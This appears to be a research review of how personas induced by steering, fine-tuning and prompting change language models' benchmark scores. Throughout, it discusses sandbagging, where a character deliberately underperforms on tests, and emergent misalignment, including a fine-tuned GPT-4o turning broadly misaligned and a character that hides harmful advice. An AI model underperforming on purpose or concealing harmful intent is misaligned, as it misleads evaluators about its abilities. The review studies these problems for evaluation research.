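# Capability retention in personas induced by activation steering and by fine-tuning

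## How characters are induced and how their abilities are measured

A persona, or character, is a stable pattern of traits and manner that a large language model shows across conversations. Developers train chat models to be helpful and polite assistants, but the same model can also write as a sarcastic assistant, a timid one or a saboteur. Researchers can induce a persona with a prompt, activation steering or fine-tuning. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it runs, called activations, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, often on a few thousand examples.

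Either change may affect what the model can do as well as how it behaves. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, into a "misaligned" character that hides harmful advice under a helpful surface. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Such training does not always cause a large drop, since the same method lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, only from 74.1% to 73.5%. The training may have damaged Llama's knowledge, or the knowledge may be intact and the character may give wrong answers because it is malicious. On some tests, the character may also answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read, such as a taunt instead of a letter. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. If the ability is only hidden,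 a low score understates what a misaligned model could do.

### Steering with a vector

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream, a vector for each token that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 blocks of layers. Because layers only add to the stream, anything a researcher adds partway through stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it.

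Steering relies on this. The researcher records the activations h⁺ at one layer on examples that show a trait, and the activations h⁻ on examples that lack it, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as topic and grammar, largely cancels out. The remainder is the steering vector. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the stream h at that layer with

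h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering coefficient, sets the strength of the intervention. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs of examples from questions with two possible answers, A and B. The examples in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final letter, which selects the answer that shows the behaviour in one example and the opposite answer in the other. The researchers computed a steering vector from the activations at that letter, then added it at every token after the user's prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a coefficient of 1 raised the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes that humans want to make, from 0.57 to 0.83, and a coefficient of −1 lowered it to 0.45. A persona vector is a steering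 vector for a character trait, which researchers extract from responses written with and without the trait.

The coefficient has a limited useful range. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made open-ended text worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the multipliers they used. A plausible reason is that the later layers were trained on residual streams of ordinary size and direction, and adding a large αv produces a stream unlike those. Many features also share the stream, so a direction for malice may overlap with directions used for arithmetic.

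Coefficients from different models are not comparable, because the vectors and the streams differ in length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports a relative strength,

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / average ‖h‖

which is the length of the added vector as a share of the typical length of the stream at that layer. Raj treats the cost in capability as a separate measurement from the change in behaviour, since a setting that produces the trait well can still spoil something else.

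### Training an adapter

Fine-tuning for a character usually begins with example conversations, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until responses like those in the examples become more probable. Many experiments use a LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make such training cheap. The original weight matrix W stays frozen. Training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, and their product supplies the update:

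W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A square matrix of width 4,096 has almost 17 million entries; at rank 64, the setting of Maiya and colleagues, B and A together have about half a million. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original. Subtracting BA at any later time gives back the original weights, and multiplying BA by a fraction weakens the change. (Papers on LoRA also use the letter α, for a scaling constant that has nothing to do with the steering coefficient.)

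For an input x, the frozen matrix gives Wx and the adapted one gives Wx + BAx, so the shift BAx depends on the input. At rank 1, for example, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the shift is b multiplied by the number a·x. The shift always lies along b, much as a steering vector always lies along v, but its size depends on how well x matches a and is zero for some inputs. An adapter can therefore learn a character that appears in financial advice but barely affects answers about organic chemistry. Whether it does depends on the training data.

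Activation steering adds the same vector αv to the activations at every token where the researcher applies it, whether the user asks for life advice or a derivative. It therefore shifts the activations even on prompts where the trait is irrelevant, though the effect on the final text varies between prompts because later layers process the shifted activations nonlinearly. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a related limit: the added vector is the same however much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the coefficient alone does not determine the result.

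An adapter's flexibility is also a risk, because training can store new content in the weights, such as specific wrong answers to certain kinds of question. A fixed vector holds only one direction, which is too little to encode a list of false facts. The two methods are still closely related. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which one can reproduce the other.

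### Emergent misalignment

Some characters arise without anyone designing them. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misaligned behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered it by accident in late 2024, while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained unmarked security holes. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. Betley writes in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* that he does not know why he asked about alignment. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give, but it then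 gave a clearly misaligned answer when asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They could reverse it with a few hundred harmless examples. Rates of misalignment vary widely between models and datasets. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define the effect as "a genuine behavioural change rather than a loss of capability", so under this definition any claim to have found it requires a capability test.

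### The tests and their scoring

Research on induced characters repeatedly uses a few benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks scored in a fixed way.

| Benchmark | Content | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | One of four options |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions that simple word-matching methods got wrong | One option, usually of four |
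| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic | A number, usually after written working |
| IFEval | Requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length | Free text |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 tasks, mostly in reasoning, on which earlier models trailed the average human rater | A short answer or an option |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | Options or free text |

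A deceptive character should do badly on TruthfulQA, so a drop in its score may reflect its deceptiveness more than any loss of knowledge. Similarly, a disobedient character may score poorly on IFEval even if it can still follow instructions.

There are two common ways to mark a multiple-choice question. In likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The program presents the question x, takes each option y in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of that option:

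L(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) divides L by the number of tokens so that long options are not at a disadvantage. It uses this scoring method only for open-weight models, because closed models do not expose the probabilities. An evaluator can score the full text of each option or only its letter, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that predicting a letter is much simpler. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the model respond in its own words and then search the response for an answer.

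Scoring by the probability of the first token and scoring by the generated text can give considerably different results. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, applied both methods to the same MMLU questions. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text, and the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of the questions. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the scores were within half a point of each other. These models date from 2023, so the size of the gap may not hold for newer ones, but its cause is still relevant. Chat models tend to open with a phrase such as "Sure", which makes the first token a poor guide to the answer, and an induced character adds openings of its own. Refusals instead lower the score by text. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed the subject completely by text, while first-token scoring still credited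 it with answers.

Text scoring therefore needs a count of how many responses contain an answer at all. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate model to extract the final option from each response, with instructions not to solve the question itself, and reports a "valid answer rate". A response has no valid answer if it gives no clear final option or several conflicting ones, so a broken format lowers the rate but a clearly stated wrong answer does not.

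In the opening example, Maiya and colleagues scored all their benchmarks by likelihood, so the misaligned Llama wrote no answers that a program could misread. Unreadable answers therefore cannot explain its 13.5-point drop, but the training could still have shifted the probabilities of the options for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

A model with no knowledge of a subject should score about 25% on four-option questions by guessing at random, and about 50% on two-option questions. Panickssery and colleagues converted MMLU to a two-option format and reported the average probability of the correct option, so their figures are not directly comparable with ordinary MMLU accuracy.

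If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy on a four-option test is k + (1 − k)/4. The original Llama's 67.4% corresponds to a k of about 57%, and the misaligned character's 53.9% to about 39%. On this simple account, the training destroyed nearly a third of what the model could answer. But a character that could still answer the full 57% and deliberately chose a wrong option on about 24% of those questions would also score 53.9%. On a test of generated text, an undamaged model would get the same score if one in five of its responses were unreadable.

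### Preserved, degraded and gated capability

A capability is preserved if the changed model performs as well on it as the original, within measurement error. It is degraded if the intervention has damaged it so that the changed model cannot use it. It is gated if it is still present but the character does not display it under test.

Fine-tuning a model to be malicious need not reduce its capability. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on responses written in an evil character, and the models' MMLU scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered scores across subject areas, yet those models showed almost no malice. Wrong answers in the training data seem to lower scores more than an evil manner does. Maiya and colleagues interpret their own result in a similar way, noting that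 the written description of their misaligned character asks for misleading information and that many of its training examples gave subtly incorrect answers. Neither experiment shows whether a model trained on wrong answers has lost the right ones or has learned not to give them.

A score well below chance would be strong evidence of gating. A model that doesn't know the answers scores near chance, and to score far below it, a model must identify the right option and avoid it. Psychologists use the same logic to detect patients who feign an impairment. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried it on three small models with ten-option questions, where chance is 10%. When the prompt asked for the least likely answer, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 54.6% to 2.4% in economics. With a general instruction to underperform, however, none of the twelve combinations of model and subject dropped below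 chance. Llama 3 8B, which changed its behaviour most, concentrated its answers on the letters E and F regardless of the question, and its law score fell from 26.4% to 15.6%. Deliberate failure can thus look very much like ignorance, so a score above chance does not rule out gating. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffles the options to distinguish a preference for certain letters from avoidance of the right answer, since only the avoidance follows the answer to its new position. Both studies induced failure by prompt, so they show how the method behaves but not what a steered or fine-tuned character would do.

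A more sensitive check is to keep the vector or adapter in place and instruct the model to answer as an honest expert would. Correct answers show that the model still has the ability, but wrong answers are harder to interpret because the character may have persisted despite the new instruction.

Removing the character is informative only if the other effects of the intervention stay in place. Setting α to zero or subtracting BA restores the original model and therefore its original score, which shows only that the intervention caused the drop. A better test keeps the trained weights and removes the character, for instance by steering the fine-tuned model against the persona vector or by retraining it briefly on harmless examples. If the score then recovers, that points to gating, provided the retraining was too short to teach the lost material again. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed only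 200 samples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which is far too few to re-teach the contents of MMLU.

Degradation has no comparable positive sign. The evidence for it grows stronger if scores drift towards chance and do not recover under new instructions or when the character is removed. Even then, the trait itself may not be the cause. To test this, a study needs a matched control, an intervention of the same size or on the same prompts that lacks the trait. Raj uses random vectors of equal length, and Domingues and colleagues pair twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets with good answers to the same prompts. If the control lowers scores as much as the character does, the damage comes from the method.

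## One study of prompting, fine-tuning and steering for the same personality traits

To compare steering with fine-tuning, researchers need characters that both methods can induce, and many of them choose personality traits. The usual framework is the Big Five, a set of five dimensions on which people differ. As *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) recounts, Goldberg derived them with factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements. They are:

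- openness (creativity, curiosity)
- conscientiousness (organisation, discipline)
- extraversion (sociability, energy)
- agreeableness (cooperation, trust, empathy)
- neuroticism (anxiety, emotional instability)

None of these traits would give a character a reason to answer exam questions wrongly, so a large drop in score is harder to attribute to the character than if it were malicious.

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, used prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering to induce a high level of each trait in two instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They tested both models for knowledge and reasoning.

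### Inducing the traits

The training examples came from earlier work by an overlapping team. For *From Text to Emoji*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 short opinions about cities, actors, sports teams and other topics, each expressing one trait. A neurotic opinion about bread, for instance, expresses worry about calories. Each trait has 800 opinions for training and 200 for testing. All of the opinions show a high level of the trait, so Handa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini write a low-level counterpart to each.

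For prompting, the researchers gave the model examples of all five traits, followed by an instruction to adopt one of them "strongly and clearly". For fine-tuning, they trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for each trait, covering the attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer, with two passes through the data. Both methods used only the high-trait opinions.

For steering, the researchers used both the high-trait and low-trait texts to compute vectors at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Gemma's 26 layers, and scaled each vector to a length of 1. They tried a range of steering coefficients at each layer and measured how often the output showed the trait. Layer 15 worked best for four traits and layer 10 for agreeableness.

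The researchers took extra steps for openness because language models already sound open by default and the openness vector overlapped with conscientiousness. They kept only the clearest examples of openness, computed a second vector from the difference between openness and conscientiousness, and combined it with the first.

Handa and colleagues describe choosing the coefficient only by its effect on the trait. They mention no limit on lost capability and no score for coherence. Such a search can select a coefficient that does a lot of damage, even if a smaller one would have produced nearly as much of the trait. Because the vectors have length 1, the coefficient equals the length of the added vector. But the paper does not give the typical length of the activations, so readers cannot calculate the relative strength η.

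### Measuring trait strength and capability

Handa and colleagues scored the traits with a classifier built by Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on their own dataset to assign each text to one of the five traits. Trait strength is the share of responses given the intended label, and Handa and colleagues report its change from the unmodified model. A gain of 0.44 means that 44 more responses in every hundred received the label. This measure does not show how strongly any single response expresses the trait.

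The classifier labelled 91.9% of the test opinions correctly, and in two-thirds of its errors it confused openness with conscientiousness. It always assigns one of the five traits, so it cannot mark a response as neutral or garbled. It probably also favours fine-tuning, because the adapters and the classifier were trained on the same texts. An adapter that reproduces GPT-3.5's stock phrases for an extravert would score well even if a human reader saw little extraversion. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares the same three kinds of method and scores fluency and coherence from 1 to 5, which would help detect garbled text.

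Handa and colleagues tested capability with 350 MMLU questions, 50 from each of seven subjects, and 53 tasks from the first level of GAIA, which tests AI assistants' reasoning and real-world knowledge. They also used BBQ, which measures social bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4.1 Mini extracted the final answer from each response. A response without an answer presumably counts as wrong, and the researchers do not report how often that happened.

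They ran each benchmark once. With 350 MMLU questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 7 percentage points if the runs are independent, and somewhat less if both runs use the same questions. One GAIA task changes the score by almost 2 points.

### Results

The table gives the results for steering and LoRA on Gemma-2-2B as changes from each method's own baseline. A change of 0.01 in MMLU or GAIA is one percentage point, and a positive change in BBQ means more stereotyped answers.

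| Trait | Method | Trait strength | MMLU | GAIA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Steering | +0.64 | −0.14 | −0.06 | +5.1 |
| | LoRA | +0.78 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −9.4 |
| Agreeableness | Steering | +0.44 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −29.7 |
| | LoRA | +0.97 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −6.0 |
| Neuroticism | Steering | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −29.7 |
| | LoRA | +0.95 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −14.3 |
| Openness | Steering | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −1.9 |
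| | LoRA | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +22.3 |
| Conscientiousness | Steering | +0.29 | −0.43 | −0.04 | +22.1 |
| | LoRA | +0.78 | +0.01 | −0.06 | −12.4 |

LoRA produced a stronger trait than steering in all five cases and lowered MMLU accuracy less in four. The exception was openness, where steering lowered accuracy by 3 points and LoRA by 9, a gap within the margin of error. For agreeableness, LoRA raised trait strength more than twice as much as steering and lowered accuracy less than a third as much. Averaged over the five traits, steering raised trait strength by 0.39 and lowered MMLU accuracy by 26 points, while LoRA raised trait strength by 0.74 and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Prompting raised trait strength by 0.69 and also lowered accuracy by 7 points.

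These figures do not fit the paper's abstract, which says that fine-tuning achieves the strongest traits "at the cost of degraded task performance" and that steering offers "competitive effectiveness". The discussion section also describes steering as a middle ground between prompting and fine-tuning. The results section is closer to the table, since it describes steering's losses on MMLU as larger and fine-tuning's as smaller and dependent on the trait. Handa and colleagues' abstract on the NeurIPS 2025 workshop page is worded slightly differently but keeps the sentence about fine-tuning degrading task performance.

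The abstract has some support if the comparison is with prompting on GAIA, where Gemma's score rose by 6 to 9 points under prompting and fell by 4 to 8 under LoRA. But the rises amount to three to five tasks, and all five traits share a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every trait would appear to improve on it.

The paper's "stability" score also makes steering look better than it was. It averages the raw changes on the three benchmarks, and since BBQ changes run into the tens while MMLU changes are fractions of one, a large loss on MMLU barely affects the result. Steering for conscientiousness ranks first among all combinations of method and trait, despite losing 43 points on MMLU.

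On LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning caused almost no measurable loss of capability. Four of the five adapters raised trait strength by 0.84 to 1.00, while the openness adapter raised it by only 0.06. No MMLU score changed by more than 0.03, and no GAIA score fell. Jain and colleagues had found much the same with a nearly identical recipe on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where scores on 200 MMLU questions and 200 GSM8K questions changed by at most 3 points. The capability loss from LoRA on Gemma may therefore be specific to small models, or to that Gemma model.

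Neither the main table nor the appendices include steering results for LLaMA-3-8B, so all the evidence against steering in this study comes from one model with about 2 billion parameters.

### Steered scores below chance

A loss of 45 points is hard to interpret without the starting score, and Handa and colleagues' appendices list only changes in accuracy. Accuracy cannot be negative, so the steering baseline must have been at least 45%. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives 52.2% on MMLU for the 2B model before instruction tuning, with five solved examples in the prompt. If the baseline was near that figure, the steered scores were roughly as follows.

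| Trait | Layer | Steering coefficient | Change in MMLU | Score from a baseline of 52.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 15 | 110 | −0.03 | 49% |
| Extraversion | 15 | 200 | −0.14 | 38% |
| Neuroticism | 15 | 200 | −0.25 | 27% |
| Conscientiousness | 15 | 250 | −0.43 | 9% |
| Agreeableness | 10 | 100 | −0.45 | 7% |

Two of the scores would lie far below the chance level of 25%. The true baseline may differ from 52.2%, since Handa and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model and only seven subjects. But the baseline would have to be 70% for the agreeableness score to end at 25%, close to the 71.3% that *Gemma 2* reports for the much larger 9B model. A different question format could not plausibly raise the baseline that far, because the 2B model's scores had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points across twelve combinations of prompt and scoring format.

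If anything, the baseline was probably lower. Jain and colleagues measured 45% for the unmodified LLaMA-3-8B on college biology and computer science questions, while the Gemma report lists 66.6% for the same model on all of MMLU. The subjects and prompts differ, but the gap suggests that tests of this kind can give scores well below the published ones. A lower baseline would put the steered scores even further below chance.

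Lost knowledge cannot explain a score of 7%, or about 25 of the 350 questions, because guessing alone would get about 88 right. The model must either have avoided the correct options or failed to give a usable answer to most of the questions. An agreeable or conscientious character has no reason to avoid correct answers, so missing or unreadable answers are the much more likely cause. About 86% of the agreeable model's responses would have lacked a usable answer if the rest were as accurate as the assumed baseline before steering, or about 71% if the rest were pure guesses.

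Stronger steering seems to have caused much of the MMLU loss. At layer 15, the loss was 3 points at a coefficient of 110, 14 and 25 points for the two traits steered at 200, and 43 points at 250. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) likewise found that increasing the coefficient on a vector for "evil" inevitably lowers MMLU. The vector's direction also matters, if the gap between extraversion and neuroticism at the same layer and coefficient is real. Agreeableness had the largest loss despite having the smallest coefficient, but the researchers steered it at layer 10. The residual stream is usually shorter in earlier layers because fewer layers have added to it, so a vector of length 100 may be larger relative to it there.

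The BBQ results contain another possible sign of failed answers. Steering for agreeableness and steering for neuroticism both changed the bias score by −29.7. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a simple explanation is that both scores fell from 29.7 to zero. That would happen if neither model ever chose one of the people in a question, either because it always answered "unknown" or because it gave no readable answer.

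The steered models still produced some sensible output, though. Steering for neuroticism led to seven fewer correct GAIA answers than the baseline, so the baseline had at least seven. Steering for agreeableness lost three and steering for conscientiousness lost two, so those models still got at least four and five right, respectively. GAIA answers are words or numbers that are hard to guess. Handa and colleagues also write that the steered text stayed coherent, although they give no score for it. On MMLU, the models may have discussed the options fluently without choosing one. The appendix lists a limit of 100 tokens per response for the prompting runs. If a similar limit applied to the steering runs, a wordy persona could have run out of tokens before answering.

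In that case, much of the knowledge may have survived steering, and the test did not measure it. The researchers could have checked this by counting the responses that gave no answer, or by scoring the same questions using the likelihood the model assigned to each option.

### LoRA's smaller losses

From the same assumed baseline, LoRA's largest losses on Gemma would leave scores of 37% for neuroticism and 39% for agreeableness. Both are above chance, so lost knowledge cannot be distinguished from unanswered questions using the scores alone. The extraversion and conscientiousness adapters provide a partial control, because they had the same rank, number of training examples and topics but did not lower Gemma's MMLU score. Training an adapter of this size on short opinions is therefore not enough to lower the score, and the losses probably come from the content of the opinions for the other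 traits.

One possible explanation is modesty. In the dataset, the neurotic opinion about a family of tropical plants expresses worry about not knowing enough to judge, and the agreeable one begins by disclaiming expertise. Training an adapter on many such opinions might make a model less likely to commit to an answer on exam questions it could answer, which would make this a gated capability. Handa and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by telling the fine-tuned model to answer as a confident expert. Some of the difference between traits may also be noise, since there was only one run per adapter.

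### Weaknesses in the comparison

The methods learned from different material, because only steering used the low-trait texts. A different model wrote those texts, so any difference in length or vocabulary between GPT-4.1 Mini's and GPT-3.5's writing stays in the vector. All five vectors may contain a component unrelated to personality. Handa and colleagues also included no matched control, such as a random vector of the same magnitude.

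Each method also had its own baseline. Handa and colleagues recommend against comparing absolute scores between methods, because the baselines varied from run to run. Comparing changes in score does not fully solve the problem. If the LoRA runs on Gemma started from 40%, for example, a loss of 15 points would have brought the model down to chance, and LoRA's losses would look small partly because the score could not fall much further. By contrast, *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) uses identical inputs and generation settings with and without the persona.

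The study did not match the methods for trait strength. For agreeableness, this probably makes steering look better than a matched comparison would, since LoRA induced far more of the trait and still lost less accuracy. Raising the steering coefficient to match LoRA would probably have reduced accuracy further, and might not have strengthened the trait, because the researchers had already searched for the most effective setting. A lower coefficient might have kept most of the trait with much less loss of accuracy, but the paper reports capability at only one setting per trait. Testing this would require measuring trait strength and capability at a range of steering strengths, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does for MMLU on the same Gemma model.

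## Personality traits set by prompt and by neuron steering

A prompt can give a model a personality trait without changing its weights or adding anything to its activations. In Handa and colleagues' study, such prompts lowered Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score by an average of 7 points. Larger models can lose more than 7 points or almost none, depending on the trait and the model. Scores under prompting are also a useful comparison for neuron steering, a form of activation steering that changes selected units inside the network, because neuron steering has produced far larger losses.

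### Prompts for low conscientiousness

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with prompts for a high, medium and low level of each Big Five trait. The prompts use adjectives that psychologists treat as markers of each trait. The prompt for low conscientiousness tells the model to match a description that begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and adds six similar adjectives. A medium prompt specifies a level that is neither high nor low. The researchers put each prompt in the system message and asked MMLU questions without solved examples.

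| Model | MMLU without a persona | High conscientiousness | Medium | Low | Change under low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 67.8% | −16.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8% | 76.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% | −8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.9% | −4.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89.0% | 88.5% | 88.2% | 86.3% | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% | −1.1 |

All five models adopted the trait about equally when describing themselves. On a 300-item personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, their conscientiousness scores fell from 3.4–4.1 without a persona to 1.0–1.3 with the low-conscientiousness prompt. A model's questionnaire score is therefore a poor predictor of how badly it does on a test.

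GPT-4.1's drop is the clearest candidate so far for a gated capability. A prompt cannot damage a model the way fine-tuning and steering can, because the model processes it as ordinary text, with the same weights it used to score 84.6%. The extra text could still lower the score by itself, but the medium prompt adds similar text and lowered GPT-4.1's score by only 0.2 points.

GPT-4.1 kept its MMLU accuracy under two longer prompts that combine low conscientiousness with low agreeableness, one adding high neuroticism and the other high extraversion. It scored 84.1% and 83.7% respectively, within a point of its baseline. The model still responded to the prompts. With the extraverted version, its questionnaire score for conscientiousness was only 1.17, and its accuracy on a test of commonsense moral judgement fell from 71.4% to 40.6%. GPT-4.1 can thus answer the MMLU questions while playing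 a character that describes itself as careless, so the loss under the shorter prompt probably comes from how the model responds to that prompt.

Fitz and colleagues raise the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test despite being able to do better. The scores alone do not show how GPT-4.1 lost its points. It would score 67.8% if a fifth of its responses contained no readable answer and it kept its usual accuracy on the rest, or if it guessed at random on about 28% of the questions. Fitz and colleagues do not report how many responses lacked an answer. When they challenged the model's answers to factual questions in another test, the careless GPT-4.1 changed its answer 98.8% of the time, compared with 9.5% without a persona. They do not report whether the new answers were right, which would have helped show whether the character was holding back answers it knew.

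The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest baselines and lost the least, which does not fit Fitz and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models react more strongly because they are better at acting out a described character. Llama-3-70B did lose more than Llama-3-8B, which is consistent with that suggestion. The most harmful trait also varies by model. Llama-3-8B lost 11.7 points under high neuroticism and 10.9 under low agreeableness, more than twice its loss under low conscientiousness.

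Prompt wording may also matter. In an appendix, the researchers varied the tone and word order of the conscientiousness prompts. Averaged over these versions, MMLU accuracy was 86.2% for high conscientiousness and 82.2% for low. The effect was in the same direction as with the original wording, but the gap was much smaller than GPT-4.1's original 16.7 points, perhaps partly because the average includes models that barely reacted to the prompts.

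### Characters that show too much ability

A prompted character can also show an ability it should lack. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 recent models act in line with a persona during everyday tasks such as ordering a meal. Each persona is a profile with hundreds of attributes, and the task never mentions the trait under test. They call one failure capability intrusion, in which a model playing an elementary school student spontaneously solves a problem with formal algebra. They think the model fails to suppress what it learned in training. They give no failure rate, so the example shows only that characters do not reliably hide ability.

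Their other results may explain why a personality questionnaire predicts test scores so poorly. They gave models the same 140 scenarios as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop application. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stayed in character in 119 scenarios on the questionnaire, but broke character in 17 of those in the desktop application. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna stayed in character in 120 on the questionnaire and broke character in 37 of those. Some of these failures may come from difficulty with the interface. Even so, a model that describes a trait correctly does not necessarily act on it when the task changes. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's normal MMLU scores under the two longer prompts.

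### How neuron steering works

Neuron steering acts inside a transformer's feed-forward layers. Each of these layers turns the residual stream into several thousand intermediate values, called neurons, and uses them to compute what it adds back to the stream. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 of these neurons. *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) selects about 20,000 of them for each trait.

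They first prompt the model to answer thousands of questions about everyday situations, both as a person with a high level of the trait and as a person with a low level. For each neuron, they then compare how often its activation is above zero:

δ = P(active | high trait) − P(active | low trait)

A neuron with δ above 10 percentage points counts as a high-trait neuron, and one with δ below −10 points as a low-trait neuron. To induce a high level of the trait, the researchers raise each high-trait neuron from its original value n to

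n′ = n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ)

and set any positive value of a low-trait neuron to zero. Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal values, f(δ) is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of δ, and γ sets the strength. To induce a low level, they swap the two groups.

This intervention makes thousands of neurons much more active than usual throughout the response. With γ at 1.4, the setting for Llama-3-8B, a neuron with a δ of 10 points gains about half of a₉₅ at every token, and one with a δ of 30 points gains slightly more than the full a₉₅. Deng and colleagues found that raising γ or selecting more neurons strengthened the trait but made the text less fluent, so they chose γ to maintain a minimum level of fluency.

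The method induces traits about as strongly as fine-tuning. With ChatGPT as the judge, neuron steering scored an average of 9.43 out of 10 on Llama-3-8B and LoRA fine-tuning scored 9.61. (Each score adds a rating out of 5 for the high version of a trait to one for the low version.)

Jiaqi Chen and colleagues used the same method to study how steering affects ability in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They induced high and low levels of all five traits and compared each of the ten settings with the unsteered model. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Besides IFEval, BBH and GSM8K, they used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, a set of expert-level, four-option science questions; and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning.

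The steered and unsteered models answer the same questions under the same settings and always choose the most probable next token, so any difference in score must come from the steering. But steering changes thousands of neurons, and we cannot tell from this comparison whether the difference comes from the trait or from other effects of those changes.

### Opposite traits with the same effect

Across the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised the average IFEval score, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and lowered the average BBH score. Low extraversion lowered BBH the most, by 39.5 points, from 61.8% in the unsteered models to about 22%.

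These results are hard to explain by personality alone. If diligence helped a model follow instructions, carelessness should make it worse, yet both settings raised IFEval. Similarly, high and low extraversion both lowered BBH. The change in score under each setting can be divided into a part that both poles of a trait share and a part that differs between them:

shared part = (change under high + change under low) / 2

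gap = change under high − change under low

For example, if the high setting lowered a score by 10 points and the low setting lowered it by 30, the shared part would be −20 and the gap +20. The shared part may come from the intervention itself, because both settings boost one large group of neurons and silence another. The gap is therefore a better measure of the trait's effect.

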